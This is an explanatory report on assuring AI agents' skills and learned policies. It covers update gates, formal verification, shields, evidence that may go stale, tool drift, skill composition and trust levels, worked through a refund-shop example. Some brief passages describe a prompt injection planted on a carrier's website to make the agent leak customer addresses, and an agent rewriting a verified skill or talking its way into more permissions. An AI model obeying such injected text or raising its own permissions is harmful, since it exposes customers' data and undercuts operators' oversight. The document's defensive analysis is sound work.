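The paired gate missed 60% of its opportunities. Mixing old examples into the training prevented forgetting without a gate, and the only updates that violated the standard were 15 that improved the new task too little. With the worse training method, nearly every update violated the standard, so a gate would have been valuable. A gate is more useful when the proposed updates are worse, as was also the case with the retrained attack detectors that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied.

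The task was also unusually easy. Each run was a single push, and one of the four proposals in every round was built to leave the old tasks unchanged. A large network that controls a real robot would probably change its results more often, so the paired gate would need more runs.

Ma and Wu also point out that skills can disappear if the gate always compares updates with the first version. If a robot's success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, such a gate measures a loss of only four points and passes the update. Their gate therefore raises the reference once the data show that an admitted policy is at least as good as the stored one.

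### Proving something about the network itself

Formal verification can cover every input in a range, including those that never occurred in logs or trials. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original table of advice took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained a prototype of 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network had 300 neurons in its hidden layers, took five inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and gave one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

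In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that could prove statements about these networks. For example, it proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Such proofs are difficult because each neuron either passes a signal on or outputs zero, so 300 neurons allow up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Reluplex avoided most of them by considering both cases for a neuron only when it had to. Some proofs still took many hours, and the solver found counterexamples to some properties.

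Most later tools start by calculating ranges of values, much like the analysis of scripts for a skill's permissions. Suppose one neuron in the refund network computes h = max(0, 201 − amount), and the network pays only if h − 0.5 is positive. One calculation covers all 800 whole-dollar amounts from $201 to $1,000. Across that range, 201 − amount lies between −799 and 0, so h is 0 and the network never pays.

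With many neurons, the ranges become too wide. If two neurons always equal each other and lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a tool that treats them separately can only bound it between −1 and 1. To narrow that range, the tool must track how the neurons are related or split the inputs into smaller ranges, whose number can grow exponentially.

By 2025, neural network verification tools could check many of the ACAS Xu properties within seconds or minutes. They could also handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for much narrower claims, such as that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture don't change its label. What these tools can verify in 2025 and 2026 therefore depends on the property as much as on the network's size. They can realistically verify a claim about every input to a small controller with a few numerical inputs,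 but for a large network they can usually verify only claims about inputs close to a particular one.

Even a complete proof for ACAS Xu would cover only one piece of advice at a time. An encounter involves many, along with sensor errors and pilots or autopilots that respond late, so the proof wouldn't show that two aircraft never collide. The developer also has to run the proof again after any retraining, because retraining changes the weights.

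### Moving the burden of proof to a shield

An operator can also constrain the network's actions with a simpler component, without proving anything about the network itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues derive such a component, called a *shield*, from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that could lead to a violation of the rule. Control engineers have long used a related design, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a more capable one approaches the edge of its safe range.

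The shield has to act while a safe action still exists. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop, and a reaction time of half a second adds another metre. If the shield takes over when the robot is 2.5 metres from a shelf, it is too late, even if its rule against collisions is correct. A proof that the shield prevents collisions depends on the brakes, the sensors and the model of the robot's movement, but not on the network's weights. If the proof holds for any action the policy chooses, the developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

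For the shop, the code that blocks payments above $200 without approval is a shield. Its fallback is to do nothing and ask a manager. Doing nothing is safe for a refund, but not for a vehicle in the middle of a junction. Some shields are themselves neural networks, and these need evidence of their own. Tangri and Calliess mention a robot method with a learned shield.

If a shield replaces some of the old policy's actions, the logged actions no longer follow that policy's probabilities. The importance weights are then wrong unless the shop records what the policy chose, what the shield did, and the probability of the final action.

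### Which of these applies to a language-model agent?

Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If the shop trains its refund agent this way, the resulting policy is stored in weights, but each action consists of many tokens, and one refund conversation may involve thousands of tokens.

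Importance weighting is possible in principle, because a language model assigns a probability to every token. But an operator who rents the model may not be able to see these probabilities, and common sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens. The length of the conversations is a bigger problem. Tangri and Calliess measure how much two policies differ at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. If D is small and similar at every step, the logarithm of the weight after T steps has an average of about −DT and a standard deviation of about √(2DT). With D = 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, the average is −10 and the standard deviation is 4.5. A typical conversation then has a weight of about 1 in 22,000, so the shop would learn almost nothing from its logs about the new model as a whole.

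The shop could learn more about a single decision, such as whether to pay, replace or ask a manager after reading the same complaint. That leaves three actions to consider instead of thousands of tokens, and the shop can estimate the new model's probabilities by running it repeatedly on each logged complaint without sending the answers. The estimate requires that the old agent sometimes made each choice in similar cases. It covers only that decision, because a customer who gets a different answer may reply differently.

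Trials, including paired comparisons of the old and new models, apply more directly to a policy stored in weights. They need to cover a broad set of old tasks, since training on refunds could also change how the agent handles passwords or complaints. Simulated customers make these trials cheaper. But if another model plays the customer during training, the agent may learn to satisfy that model instead of real customers, and further conversations with the same model won't reveal the mistake.

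Formal verification of a whole frontier language model is infeasible in 2026. These models are thousands of times larger than the image classifiers that verification tools can handle. Developers also can't express most of the relevant properties as ranges of numbers. "Never pay more than $200 without approval" is precise once the agent calls the payment system, but "never mislead a customer" has no agreed mathematical form. The shop could still verify a small separate network, such as one that scores refund requests for fraud from a few numbers.

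Shielding carries over best, because an agent can act on the payment system only through tool calls that the shop's software can block. Metere's proofs for skills depend on the same idea, and they too assume that the model may request anything. A shield can enforce the $200 limit, prevent a second payment for the same order and restrict which servers the agent contacts, whatever training did to the weights. But it would need the delivery date, the condition of the parcel and the shop's rules in a form that ordinary code can check to decide whether a customer is owed $150. If the shop has that information, it may not need a trained policy for the decision. Otherwise, the evidence for the refund has to come from trials and from people who check the results.

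## Does old evidence hold when conditions change or skills are combined?

Suppose version 3 of issue_refund has passed its trials and the head of support has approved it. A month later the shop starts selling in another country, switches to a newer model and lets the agent call track_parcel during a refund. The skill's files are the same, but the shop gathered its evidence under different conditions. It could repeat every test after every change, which would be safe but expensive, or keep every old result and risk relying on one that is now wrong.

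### Which results still count?

In *SCAFFOLD*, Nami Cho and Shailja Gupta propose deciding separately for each result whether it still holds. They assign trust to one claim about one intended use, such as "version 3 may pay this refund, to this customer, under today's rules". Each claim's record lists the skill's version, the context, the evidence, the assumptions and any known *defeaters*, which are facts that cancel the support a piece of evidence gave.

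Each piece of evidence supports its claim only under certain premises. For example, a test may show that the refund skill sends valid requests to the payment system, but the result is useful only while that system interprets requests in the same way. If R(e, φ) is the set of premises that connect evidence e with claim φ, the evidence carries over from an old context c₁ to a new context c₂ only if

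Pres(r, c₁, c₂) = true for every r in R(e, φ)

Pres checks whether premise r still holds and returns true, false or unknown. If any premise is unknown, the evidence doesn't count in the skill's favour. But an operator can't discard an old failed test just because the context has changed, since the failure may still be a reason to refuse.

Cho and Gupta apply this to a refund skill much like the shop's. The skill has passed tests on refunds of up to $100 in region A, where no supervisor has to approve them. Then a customer in region B asks for $150, and region B's rules require a supervisor's approval.

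| Old evidence | Does it carry over? | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the payment system have the right format | Yes, if the payment system treats them as before | Keep the result, but only for the format |
| Refunds of up to $100 follow the rules | No, because $150 is outside the tested range | Test the larger amount |
| Refunds need no approval | No, because region B requires it | Get a supervisor's approval |
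| An earlier refund reached the customer | Unresolved, because payments may settle differently in region B | Check a new payment if the claim needs it |
| The skill passed tests that one model wrote from its own specification | Not as independent confirmation | Look for an outside check |

The agent must wait for the supervisor and refuse the refund if nobody can approve it. A good conventional gate, which compares each request with the current rules, would also stop this payment. Cho and Gupta say so and don't present the case as proof that their method is better. The method's possible advantage is that the shop also learns which results it can keep.

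Evidence can carry over in one direction only. Tests of a skill that could only read records don't support letting it delete them, although tests with the broader permission may support the narrower use. When several small changes happen in a row, the shop has to keep checking against the full original list, because comparing each month only with the month before can miss a premise that nobody recorded at the start.

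### Nine results kept, three rerun

In a second hypothetical example, a skill for checking invoices has passed 12 checks, three each on permissions, reading source documents, calculating tax and delivering the audit log. The company then installs a new version of its tax engine, which rounds differently. Only the three tax checks relied on the old rounding, so under this method the company keeps the other nine results and repeats those three checks.

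If each check costs k, repeating them all costs 12k. The selective approach costs 3k + h, where h is the cost of finding out what each result depends on and whether those premises still hold. The saving is

12k − (3k + h) = 9k − h

If each check takes 20 minutes, the nine that the company skips would have taken three hours. The company saves an hour if reviewing the premises takes two hours, but loses an hour if it takes four. The company may still need to test a complete invoice, because correct tax and correct document reading don't guarantee a correct invoice.

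The method fails if the list of premises is incomplete. Suppose the new rounding also affects how the skill reads amounts from documents, but nobody has recorded this connection. The company would then keep three results that no longer hold. The backup skill's premises were also incomplete, because they left out restoring the database. Cho and Gupta prove that evidence remains admissible if the list is complete, every premise still holds and no defeater applies, but they acknowledge that this guarantee depends mostly on the list being complete.

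They report no experiments. Programmers have also studied since the 1990s how to choose which tests to repeat after a change, and *incremental assurance* updates a safety argument as evidence and doubts change. Given the same information about dependencies, either approach might keep the same nine results with the same effort. Until someone compares the proposal with these approaches, its most reliable benefit is a standard way to record what each test result depends on.

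### Tools that change behind the same name

The shop can act on a failed premise only if it notices the failure. The tax engine's change came with a new version number, but many changes don't. Agents often call external tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks to 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers, with every server fixed to an exact version. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their usual variation.

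Three of the seven were weather tools with ordinary content updates. Three others returned differently worded error messages after a reinstall of the same version, because that version accepted a range of releases of another library. The last recommends documentation for Amazon's cloud services. The distance between its new and recorded responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 to 1.00 within 55 days. None of these changes is evidence of an attack, but a skill that relied on the old responses could have stopped working even though no version number changed.

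ProbeID detects such changes by recording a tool's responses to up to 512 test requests when the operator admits it. Later, it resends a secret, random selection of these requests and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. The selection is secret because an attacker who knew which requests to expect could answer those correctly and falsify the rest.

Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID on an agent with 16 tasks after replacing some tools with altered copies. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 tool calls they could verify returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting 9 tasks. The benchmark counted every task as a success in both cases, so a record of completed tasks would not have revealed the wrong values.

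The remaining wrong values came from two altered tools, and none of the recorded requests could reveal the changes. One tool stores data between calls, and the test requests were for data that had never been stored.

Small changes are also difficult to catch. If a change affects one input in twenty, 59 random requests have a 95% chance of including an affected one, since 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. But ProbeID's standard thresholds tolerate small differences, and they missed such changes on 14 of 22 tools that ran locally. Stricter thresholds, which the researchers added after seeing the results, caught more. One of the stricter tests also refused every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers. A refusal is therefore a reason for the shop to test the skill again with the changed tool, but only weak evidence that the change is malicious.

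### Falling back when a step stops working

A skill can also include fallbacks for when its assumptions fail. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) stores each skill as a notebook in which every step has a stated purpose, written instructions and sometimes code. Small programs check the state of the website before and after each step. If the code no longer fits, the agent follows the written instructions for that step, and if those fail too, it works from the purpose alone. If the payment page were redesigned, code that clicks an old button would fail its check, but the agent could still read "pay the remaining amount to the original card" and find the new button.

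A step can be written instructions or code, depending on the evidence about it. When enough earlier runs support a step, the system proposes turning it into code. If the code needs repair too often, the system changes the step back to written instructions. It retires a skill whose repairs have used too many tokens. Each change must pass validation before it enters the library.

The researchers tested this on 180 tasks in GitLab, a web application for managing software projects. They let three systems learn on GitLab 15 and then used the results, without further learning, on GitLab 18. The other two systems give the model its past experience as advice. The table shows the number of tasks solved:

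| System | Fresh start on GitLab 18 | With material from GitLab 15 |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

With AWM and ReasoningBank, the agent would have done better without its old experience. SKILL.nb avoided this loss, but its old skills added only one success, and on GitLab 16 they led to three fewer. Falling back therefore protected the agent from outdated skills but did not make them useful again.

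A skill that has worked before can fail even when the software version hasn't changed. El Hattami and colleagues took tasks that each system had solved once and repeated them three times, with reworded requests and different starting pages. SKILL.nb succeeded all three times on 91.7% of its tasks, compared with 76.2% for ReasoningBank and 71.6% for AWM. Repairs then recovered 72.9% of SKILL.nb's failures and caused regressions in 4.2% of cases, compared with 15% to 17% for the other systems. On a harder set of tasks, removing the checks around each step raised SKILL.nb's regression rate from 3.3% to 18.6%, which is good evidence that the checks matter. However, these were benchmark tasks, and a badly written check could lead the agent to take the wrong steps.

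### Retesting what is already in the library

A skill's stated conditions can also be wrong from the start, and new experience may expose the mistake. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a contract that states when it applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. After a task, the system compares whether the agent met the contract with whether the task succeeded. The contract may be too loose if the agent met every criterion but the task failed, or too strict if the agent broke it and succeeded.

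A model then proposes a revised contract, and the system tests it on stored runs. The revised contract must disagree with the outcomes no more often than the old one and must not reject a larger share of the successful runs. Its average accuracy on successes and failures must be at least as high as the old contract's. It must also not change the skill's protected purpose.

On household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, the variants had these success rates:

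| How the library changes | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 73.4 |
| New skills, no revisions | 68.8 |
| New skills and revisions, without the test on stored runs | 75.0 |
| New skills and tested revisions | 95.3 |

The system accepted 10 revisions with the test and 46 without it. Of those 46, 9 made a contract worse on at least one of the three measures. The gap of 20 points probably overstates the effect of the test on the library, because training changed the agent's policy at the same time. When Ma and colleagues froze the trained policy and changed only the library, the agent solved 78.6% of tasks without skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the final one. The additions and revisions together added about six points, although the agent had trained with the evolving library and may have adapted to it.

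Stored runs are old evidence too. Suppose the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, and the contract is revised to match. The new contract would reject past refunds made on day 20, which are recorded as successes. The test would therefore block a correct revision unless someone first removed the runs that relied on the old rule.

### A newer model may not need the skill

When the shop changes its model, some skills may become unnecessary because the new model can do the work unaided. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, call such a skill *internalized*. The usual way to find one is to compare the model's scores with and without the skill and retire the skill if the difference is close to zero. But two opposite situations produce the same small difference:

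| State | Score with the skill | Score without it | Difference | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has internalized the skill | High | High | About zero | Retire it for this model |
| The skill works | High | Low | Large | Keep it |
| Neither the model nor the skill can do the task | Low | Low | About zero | Repair it or keep it for other models |

The researchers drew skills at random from a public collection, generated a task for each and tested them with four open-weight models. For Qwen3.6-27B, a rule based on the difference between the scores with and without the skill retired 57.5% of the skills in the last group, where the model still needed help. The researchers' own rule instead retires a skill when the model scores 80% or more without it. A high score may just mean that the task was easy, so they trust it only if the skill improves another model's score on the same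 task. Nearly half of the high scores did not meet this condition.

The new rule is designed so that it can't retire a skill with a low score on the task used to judge it, so a fair comparison needs a second task. On that second task, the difference rule retired 45% of the skills that neither approach had made work, and the new rule retired 14%. This comparison includes only 29 decisions.

The skills worth keeping often differed among the four models. The new rule's verdict differed between any two models for 14% to 23% of skills, and 37% of skills had conflicting verdicts among the four. Chance variation between runs explains only part of this, because resampling one model's runs changed the verdict for 5% to 9% of skills. Of the skills that a rule retired for one model, 19% to 32% clearly helped another. A shop that uses a large model for complaints and a small one for routine refunds should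 therefore decide separately for each model which skills to keep.

Wang and colleagues tested skill retirement on SkillsBench. Deleting the 18 skills that their rule selected did not detectably change the average reward, while deleting all skills reduced it by 19.1 points. The difference rule deleted 31 skills, also without a detectable loss, so this test doesn't show which rule is better. As with the shop's test orders, three different tasks were more informative than one task repeated three times.

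A skill may restrict the agent as well as help it finish a task. If the $200 limit is written only in issue_refund's instructions, retiring the skill because the new model calculates refunds well would also remove the limit.

### Returning to the previous version

If an upgrade goes wrong, the operator may want the old version back. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested upgrades to a simulated robot arm's skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each new version has to pass four checks:

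- *Interface:* other programs can still call it.
- *Policy:* the existing rules still limit what it does.
- *Behaviour:* it doesn't act more riskily than the old version.
- *Recovery:* the system can still stop it and restore the old version.

A version that passes runs first in a sandbox and then in *shadow mode*, where it receives live inputs but its commands don't move the robot. Version 4 of the refund skill could similarly calculate amounts for real customers while version 3 continued to make the payments. After activation, a monitor checks for problems and can restore the old version.

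The checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 harmless ones. The six they missed were borderline cases, which they left to the later stages. Shadow mode caught 40% of the regressions found in the sandbox and shadow stages, including every case in which a new version kept retrying an action.

| Way of upgrading | Task success in the last round (%) | Unsafe activations in the last round (%) |
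|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5 | 0 |
| Replace the old version at once | 72.9 | 60 |
| Staged checks | 67.4 | 0 |

The staged process prevented unsafe activations, but its success rate was only about two points above that of never upgrading. Qin and colleagues also created the faults themselves, in categories that match their four checks, so the experiment provides little evidence about unanticipated faults.

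When the researchers added disturbances such as sensor noise or slow motors to the simulation after an upgrade, returning to the old version succeeded in only about 80% of attempts. An operator should therefore test a rollback before relying on it. Restoring version 3 also doesn't recover money that version 4 paid to the wrong customer. And if the payment provider has since renamed a field, version 3 may no longer work, so the shop has to keep testing the version it plans to return to.

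### Ten steps at 95%

Evidence about single skills is also hard to carry over to a combination of them. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten succeed with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Failures usually aren't independent. The whole sequence succeeds 95% of the time if they always occur together, but only 50% if they never do. The shop can't tell from the ten separate test results which of these is closer to the truth.

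An agent can get many individual steps right and still complete few tasks. In one part of Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, El Hattami and colleagues got 45.0% of the steps right with SKILL.nb, but only 4.7% of the complete tasks.

If failures are independent, each of the ten steps has to succeed about 99.5% of the time for the whole sequence to succeed 95% of the time. By the rule for trials without a failure, the shop would need 585 failure-free trials of each step to support that rate, or 5,850 in total. Testing the complete sequence would take only 59 failure-free trials to support the 95% claim. However, those trials cover only one sequence, while the results for a single step could apply to every sequence that contains it, provided the steps fit together.

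### Contracts between policies

In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), Cyrus Neary and colleagues combine trained policies by dividing a task among several sub-policies. Each sub-policy has a contract with an entry condition, an exit condition and a minimum probability p. From any state that meets the entry condition, the sub-policy must reach the exit condition with probability at least p. A planner uses these contracts, rather than the networks, to calculate which probabilities would be enough for the whole task.

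Suppose a warehouse robot has to grasp a parcel and carry it to a shelf, with an overall success rate of at least 95%. The exit condition of the grasping policy, "the parcel is in the gripper", is the entry condition of the carrying policy. The task needs

p(grasp) × p(carry) ≥ 0.95

For grasping and carrying to both succeed in 95% of attempts at a task, it's enough for each to reach 97.5%. If training gets grasping only to 96%, carrying has to reach 0.95/0.96, or about 99%. If carrying can't reach that, the planner can change the requirements again or look for another way to do the task. Because each policy has its own requirement, the developers can train and test each one separately.

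This calculation doesn't assume that failures are independent, because the carrying policy must meet its contract from every state in which the parcel is in the gripper. It therefore succeeds at least 99% of the time no matter how the grasping policy left the parcel. For the same reason, the developers can retrain the grasping policy and recheck only the grasping contract.

The words "every state" are a problem because trials cover only some of the possible states. If the old grasping policy always held parcels upright, the carrying policy was tested only on upright parcels. A retrained grasping policy that holds them at an angle still meets the exit condition, but the carrying policy may then drop them. The developers would have to test carrying with a wide range of grips or add "upright" to the exit condition. Neary and colleagues' experiments used simulated navigation tasks, where such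 conditions are easier to state precisely than in a warehouse or a conversation with a customer.

### Do the skills fit together?

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar idea to skills outside the model. Each skill has a contract that lists its preconditions, operation and output, a check on that output, and known ways of failing. The system records which skills need another skill's output and whether that output has the right format. If it doesn't, the system inserts an *adapter*, a small converter between the two skills. It also merges duplicate skills, repairs or retires poor ones, and adds missing checks.

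On ALFWorld tasks, SkillOps found the right plan in 79.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% for a planner that recorded only which skills depend on each other and 70.6% for one in which GPT-4o-mini chose the skills. Without adapters, SkillOps dropped to 13.2%, so its plans depended heavily on the connections between skills.

This is weak evidence that the combined skills would work in practice. The test didn't carry out the plans. It counted a plan as successful if it exactly matched the reference sequence of actions. The library's original skills came from SkillsBench, and it isn't clear how they help with household chores. The planners also received the correct details for each step, such as which object to pick up. Without these details, the GPT-4o-mini planner scored 51.0% instead of 70.6%.

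Song and colleagues also gave the maintained library to seven other agents without changing the agents. The agents' success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 points, which is a better estimate of what maintenance alone achieves. The gains were largest for agents that select skills by simple search, because they are the least able to avoid duplicates and broken skills on their own.

Data passed between skills can have the right format but the wrong meaning. Suppose track_parcel returns the date on which the carrier collected a parcel, and issue_refund expects the date of delivery. Both are valid dates, so no adapter is necessary, and each skill passes its own tests. But when combined, they count the 30 days from the wrong date. The shop can find this mistake by running both skills together on orders for which a person has already worked out the right refund.

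### Harmless apart, harmful together

Some combinations of skills are dangerous even when each skill works exactly as intended. For example, an agent with one skill for reading customers' addresses and another for sending messages can send an address to a stranger. It couldn't leak the addresses if it had no way to send data out or never saw them.

Metere's proofs don't rule this out. If one skill may use the capabilities D₁ and the other may use D₂, an agent with both skills can use anything in D₁ ∪ D₂. The first skill is permitted to read the address and the second is permitted to send the message, so both proofs remain valid during the leak. A gate that checks each call against one skill's manifest would approve both calls.

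The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. The shop's agent gets all three if it can both look up orders and use track_parcel. Somebody who took over the carrier's website could add an instruction to include the customer's address in the next tracking request. Restricting track_parcel to the carrier's server wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker would control that server.

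The shop can't test every combination of skills. A library of 200 skills contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. But there are far fewer kinds of capability, and ten kinds form only 45 pairs. The shop can decide which of those pairs are dangerous and have its software track what the agent has done in a session. Once the agent has read a customer's address, for instance, the software could block any outgoing request that contains it unless a person approves.

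Adding a skill can invalidate evidence about skills already in the library. If a shop judged its order-lookup skill safe because the agent had no way to send data out, that reason no longer holds once the shop installs a messaging skill. The shop then has to assess the order-lookup skill again, even though that skill's files haven't changed.

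## How much freedom should each level of evidence allow?

The shop's issue_refund skill has passed fifty test orders, its track_parcel skill has passed a scan, and nobody has looked at a third skill that the agent wrote this morning. The shop can still use all three if it limits what each may do. In several proposals from 2026, a skill with weak evidence gets narrow permissions and needs a person's approval for risky actions, and stronger evidence relaxes both limits. The proposals differ on what counts as stronger evidence and who may relax the limits.

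### Four fixed levels

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere gives every skill one of four levels, and an authorised signer records the skill's level in its manifest. The level matters mainly for *irreversible* actions. An action is reversible if the runtime can restore the earlier state without outside help, for instance by discarding a file change it still holds in a buffer. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is issuing a refund, because the shop can't get the money back on its own.

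| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that the manifest declares | Other irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Need approval every time | Need approval every time |
| Declared | A signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its manifest | Go ahead, and the runtime logs them | May need a person's approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test among agents that try to do damage | Go ahead, but the runtime stops the session if its log doesn't match what happened | May need a person's approval |
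| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its manifest | As for tested | As for tested |

Metere is inconsistent about the last column, since another passage has the runtime refuse undeclared actions outright.

Most of the freedom comes at the second level, which requires only one reviewer's signature. Tests and proofs add no permissions, and the tested level adds a control. If the head of support signed the manifest of issue_refund, the agent could make any payment the manifest declares without approval, even if nobody had run a test order. A shop that wants freedom to grow with the evidence would have to add its own rules, such as a payment limit of $50 for a declared skill and $200 for a tested one.

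An agent can't raise a skill's level. The runtime loads all levels before it reads any outside text, keeps them fixed for the whole session, and rejects any manifest whose signer isn't authorized to grant the level it lists. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, the runtime treats the edit as an irreversible action, so it requires approval and logs the skill's hash before and after. The edited version needs new verification before the next session. Without these rules, an agent could load a verified skill, rewrite it, and keep the permissions granted to the original.

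### Scores that change with experience

Other designs calculate a skill's standing from a running score. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify combines four trust signals into a number between 0 and 1 and labels each range: "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.50 and "formally verified" from 0.75. An operator might require at least "community verified" for production use. With the default weights, a skill can meet that requirement even if static analysis finds critical violations, because perfect results on the other three signals give it a score of 0.70. Bhardwaj proves that better evidence never lowers a score, but the theorem doesn't rule out such cases.

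The score also falls by about 1% for each day the skill goes without an update. A skill with a perfect score would lose the top label after 29 days, and an update would restore the label once SkillFortify had recalculated the four signals. Metere's rule instead cancels a skill's test results whenever the skill changes. This is safer because the attackers on skills.sh did their damage through updates. A skill's age can be a good reason to retest it, but an update is not evidence that it has become safer.

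Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, describe MSCE, a system that moves skills between three states. A new skill that has passed a check of its draft is *probationary*. It becomes *active* when its reliability exceeds 0.6, and the system *archives* it if repeated failures push its reliability below 0.2, where

reliability = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A single success gives 2/3, and the standard settings require only one use, so a skill can become active after working once. Four failures in a row give 1/6, which is low enough to archive the skill. In MSCE, these states determine which skills the agent retrieves by default, not what a skill may do, so promoting a skill too early mostly leads to bad advice. If the shop used the same rule to decide which skills may make payments, a skill that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of getting that permission on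 its first use. Tang and colleagues note that operators can change the thresholds.

Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, proposes a "governance gradient" that runs from full human control to full autonomy. A skill's position depends on the harm it could do, its record of use without incidents, and its *validator coverage*, the share of its requirements that small scripts can check automatically. A skill with complete coverage can run unsupervised. However, coverage includes only written requirements. If scripts check a refund's amount, currency and order number, but nobody wrote that the money must go to the customer, coverage is 100% even though a refund to the wrong person could pass every check.

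Yahoo deployed 87 skills under this framework, although not all of them had validators. In a survey of 67 engineers, the 40 active users reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, but half of them had also received a better model at about the same time. The survey measured how useful the engineers found the skills, so it provides no evidence on whether incidents became more common as oversight relaxed.

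### Fixed levels or running scores?

Metere rejects scores because an agent could gradually talk its way into more permissions. Granting a fixed level requires a definite decision, which an auditor can examine and an operator can withdraw in one step. Withdrawal isn't quite immediate, though. Metere lists as an open problem how to remove a skill from a running session after its signer has lost authority.

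Scores can also rise on easy tasks. Suppose issue_refund handles 100 routine refunds correctly and then gets its first ten foreign orders wrong. MSCE's formula still puts its reliability at 101/112, or about 0.90. The shop could keep a separate score for foreign orders, but only if it knew beforehand that foreign orders were different.

On the other hand, a fixed level doesn't reflect most of what happens after the shop grants it. A declared skill that issues ten wrong refunds keeps its permissions until somebody intervenes. The level also doesn't show whether a skill passed 20 trials or 2,000.

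Bhardwaj's scheme also ends in four labels, so the choice between numbers and categories matters less than whether strength in one kind of evidence can make up for a failure in another, and whether an agent can increase its own permissions by using a skill. Metere's tested level requires both a signer's review and a passed test, so popularity can't replace either. The shop could add the main benefit of a score by letting bad results lower a skill's level automatically while allowing only a person to raise it. An attacker could then provoke failures to get a useful skill suspended, but that would cost the shop less than a skill that automatically gained permission to make larger payments.

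Trial results can also determine how long a skill may run before somebody checks its work. Suppose each failure loses at most $200, and the shop accepts an expected loss of $1,000 between checks:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Refunds before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 86 |
| 299 | 1% | About 500 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 5,000 |

This calculation assumes that refunds in use resemble those in the trials. If an attacker waits for the trials to end, better results make the possible loss larger, because they give the skill more freedom. If all 5,000 refunds went wrong, the shop would lose $1 million. The shop therefore needs a cap on total daily payments, enforced in code, however good the skill's record is.

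### Does the log match what happened?

Metere's tested level depends on an audit-log test. For each irreversible action, the runtime logs the request, the decision and the result. After a run, the test compares two lists:

- D contains the changes that the runtime observed in a chosen set of objects, such as the files in a folder.
- S contains the actions that, according to the log, somebody approved and the runtime carried out.

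The test reduces each entry to an operation and a target, such as "delete, report.txt". The run passes if every change matches an approved, executed action and every such action matches a change. The test therefore detects actions that bypassed the gate, log entries for actions that never took place, actions that failed without an error message, and actions that hit the wrong target. For refunds, the list of changes would have to come from the payment provider's statement.

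Metere ran 27,000 simulations with 10 to 200 files, two to eight agents and up to 25 rounds. In 5,400 of them nothing was wrong, and each of the four faults occurred in another 5,400. The test made no errors. Only a programming mistake could have caused one, because Metere inserted exactly the mismatches that the test finds by definition. The simulations are a reasonable check of the software, but they don't show how often real failures take one of these four forms.

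They also show that passing reveals little about a skill. The simulated agents had roles such as clearing out old files, and the gate approved every irreversible request. The runs without faults passed even though agents were destroying files, because each deletion had an approval. A skill could likewise reach the tested level while doing any damage its manifest permits.

In a second experiment, models from ten families wrote attacks and ordinary requests. Metere's open-source runtime, which combines the log test with a scanner for sensitive data, stopped 76.3% of 4,816 attacks and none of 4,908 ordinary requests. Metere attributes the misses to outputs that weren't actual attacks, such as refusals and malformed requests, and reports that the runtime caught every attack that involved one of the four faults. But the cases Metere excludes as non-attacks also include requests whose operation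 and target looked harmless, and the content of such a request could hide an attack.

The largest gap that Metere acknowledges is that the test can pass an action with the wrong content if its target is permitted. If a manager approves a refund of $50 and the agent pays the same customer $150, the test passes because the operation and the target still match. An approved email to a customer also passes even if it contains another customer's address. The test misses data that the agent reads and sends out through a channel that neither list covers, and it may not distinguish the agent's changes from changes somebody else made to the same object. It compares the lists only after the agent acts, so it can't prevent the first wrong payment.

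### What is a person's approval worth?

Metere's main argument for verification is that if every irreversible action needs human consent, busy operators will start to approve requests without reading them. This is plausible, but Metere offers no measurements of it.

If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 33 hours, or the full working day of more than four people who know the refund rules. Ten seconds per refund would bring this below three hours, but a reviewer could then check little more than the amount. Under Metere's design, an approval request contains the action, its details and the agent's own reasoning. If text on a website has misled the agent, its reasoning may mislead the reviewer too. A useful check requires records from elsewhere, such as the carrier's delivery date, and these take time to look up.

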